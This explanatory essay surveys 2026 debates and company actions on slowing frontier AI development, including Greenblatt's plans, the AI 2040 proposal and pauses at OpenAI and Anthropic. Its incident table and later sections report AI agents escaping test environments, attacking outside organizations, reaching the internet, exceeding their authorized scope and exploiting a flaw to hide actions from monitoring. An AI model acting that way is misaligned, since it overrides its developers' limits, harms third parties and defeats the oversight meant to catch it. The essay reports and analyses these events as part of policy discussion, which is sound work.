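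AI labor can extend the safety range, but it also raises the frontier. If the frontier rises faster, the developer eventually has to wait. Most defenders of AI-assisted alignment therefore want restraint as well, and expect AI labor to shorten the wait. AI systems could also help with restraint, for instance by monitoring whether companies keep to an agreed pause. Carlsmith is unsure how much this would help if the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

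A lead over rivals makes a company safer only if the company uses it to slow down and do more safety work. A company that is three months ahead and keeps working at full speed reaches dangerous capabilities three months before its rival, having done no more safety work than if the two were tied.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains why he favors slowing down now but did not earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities and used it for alignment.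 This is close to Carlsmith's case for delaying inside the sweet spot.

### How much time different plans would provide

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts the prospects for a slowdown by how much political will exists and how much time it would buy. The last column of the table is an illustration that assumes AI lets alignment research run at four times its human pace.

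| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Alignment research that fits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | 40 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 4 to 12 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 8 to 36 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Less than in Plan C | Depends on the compute it gets |

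In Plan C, the company spends its lead on safety and aims to quickly hand the work over to AI systems, even if the arrangement is makeshift. In Plan D, the company as a whole isn't willing to wait, and a few employees do what they can with limited compute.

Current leads may be too short for some of these plans. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, cites Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. If he is right, a single American company could manage only the lower part of Plan C's range without losing first place. A government that slowed every American company at once could use the longer lead over China, but even the shortest version of Plan B would use it all up. Anything longer would require China to slow down too.

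The AI Futures Project proposed an agreement of that kind in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a scenario like *AI 2027* but offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo described the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast:

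- Buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, while allowing steady progress each year.
- Make companies publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing.
- Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
- Keep the arrangement reversible. If the agreement collapses, governments destroy the data centers built since it began.

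The fourth principle addresses a serious objection to any long pause. The world would keep building computers while AI companies waited, so if the agreement broke down, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power and go faster than before.

AI labor is central to this plan. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough for human alignment researchers working alone. He finds it plausible that they could succeed within a few years with a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. In the scenario, the countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top experts but is not yet superintelligent, and they stay at that level until alignment is solved.

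He gives several reasons why a few months would probably not be enough. A capable misaligned system may hide its aims, so developers can't count on noticing a failure and fixing it. They may have to stop and restart training more than once on the way to superintelligence, and four three-month stops would take a year. An aligned system may also take longer to train.

The AI Futures Project thinks governments could verify the agreement, because about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that are hard to hide. The monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center. But the group gives only a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like this plan will happen, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. One reader of the announcement objected that a government convinced of the danger would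 probably take over the AI companies rather than leave such systems in private hands.

### What companies promised and what they did

Plan C needs no government, so the conduct of the leading companies in 2026 is some evidence of whether it could work.

Developers' formal commitments weakened. In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This condition makes sense for a company that believes a less careful rival would take its place, but it means the pledge doesn't apply in a close race, when companies are most likely to cut corners.

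Even so, both companies later stopped some of their work:

| Company and period | Cause | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for training meant for deployment; until August 28 for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into outside organizations during security tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
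| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident | Initial training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training |

OpenAI's summer pause served several purposes. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources toward safety, and *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) attributes the slowdown to concerns about both security and alignment. OpenAI's figures on its GPU use at the time count safety and security tests together, so they don't show how much went to alignment.

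OpenAI used the September pause mainly for security work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that some of the flaws let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1.

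This was a good use of AI labor, and it may have given alignment researchers more time by widening Carlsmith's sweet spot. But 11 days is too short for much alignment research, and OpenAI restarted once its containment was better, without having to show that the model would no longer try to get out.

Anthropic's delay is longer and has a broader purpose. The company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve both security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. The company also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers. The details it has published are again mostly about security,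 so it isn't clear how much alignment research the delay is making possible.

If that research ran at four times its human pace, six weeks would produce about five and a half months' worth. The delay gains less than this relative to capabilities because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, which Amodei expects to make up for some but not all of the lost time.

Companies also held back products. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Delaying a release costs a company revenue and keeps a faulty model away from the public, but the company can still use the model to develop its successor. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow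 Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk similarly thought research was unlikely to slow down, but companies could choose not to deploy what they developed.

### A two-week head start for safety

Anthropic has also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety researchers can use the model immediately. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the period could grow over time, and he wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

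In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

The actual delay would be even shorter, because capabilities researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model makes their work 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, then during a 14-day wait they complete work that would take about nine days with the new model, so they lose fewer than five days. Over six generations they lose about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose four to six months, which is within the range of Plan C.

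The rule does more to change the balance between the two kinds of research. For two weeks, safety researchers have a better AI assistant than their colleagues in capabilities. The forum post on automated alignment research recommended a similar head start, but suggested a month. How much safety researchers gain depends on whether Anthropic gives them enough compute to use the new model heavily in that time.

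### Calls for a joint slowdown

A company that slows down alone pays the whole cost, so several proposals in 2026 aimed to slow all of them together. The employees' letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help develop a plan. Amodei took up the phrase in September and proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments.
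2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei doesn't want a complete halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to match it.

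The two governments whose cooperation the plan needs were much less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and a complaint in China's Global Times that the proposal was an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

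Evaluators have made the most progress since then. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says they have begun work at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits both companies with letting evaluators in but says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. Outside access has already been useful. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

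The second step, a shared limit on speed, is still only a proposal. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken his staff through three ideas the industry had discussed, and stressed how hard it would be for all the leading developers to agree. On November 30, the two companies published different answers within hours of each other.

Amodei wants a law because he thinks nothing else will make every company comply. His outline includes the waiting period, mandatory risk assessments, and audits by public agencies or licensed organizations with the power to block a dangerous model. He mentions the White House accord as support for evaluators, but evidently doesn't consider it enough. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up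 writing the rules.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose standards that companies would agree on among themselves. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text.

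Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't name anyone to verify compliance or set any penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements in step-by-step reasoning. A company's AI could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

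On the third step, Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help after something goes wrong, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of going faster.

### If an early lead could become permanent

A company that waits three months loses far more than three months of sales if the first company to reach powerful AI can keep its lead forever. This could happen because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a company three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same company is eight times as capable. It might then win most of the market and buy most of the world's computing power, or help its government stop everyone else.

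But a permanent lead is worth having only if the company controls its AI. A company might have a 60 percent chance of winning if it races and a 60 percent chance of controlling the system if it wins, which gives it a 36 percent chance of doing both. If waiting lowers its chance of winning to 45 percent, the extra safety work must raise its chance of control to 80 percent for the company to break even. This assumes that the company considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. If it considers that outcome less bad, a smaller improvement is enough.

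Leads may also be less durable than this argument assumes. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends largely on copying American progress, so a slower American frontier would slow China too. He therefore now favors regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He also thinks a permanent lead is dangerous in itself, because it could give a few executives or a president unchecked power. People outside the leading company therefore have their own reasons to support a joint slowdown.

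### How much the pauses prove

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a company can resist race pressure. No incident forced it, and a six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and November 18, so Anthropic was holding back while a major rival's products improved. Dickens predicted that the leading company would always say it couldn't risk stopping, but Anthropic said it could.

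The other pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed incidents. A company whose agents have broken into other organizations has legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair its systems, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. OpenAI says its September pause seriously harmed its competitive position, and it may well have. But that pause and the two-week pause in August lasted only 25 days in total, while even Plan C assumes at least two months. Neither company stopped all its capabilities research. OpenAI also complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

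Money may also have made Anthropic's delay easier. The company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before it announced the delay, so it could better afford to wait than most of its competitors. But it now has public shareholders, who may object to a longer pause if rivals start to overtake it. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.
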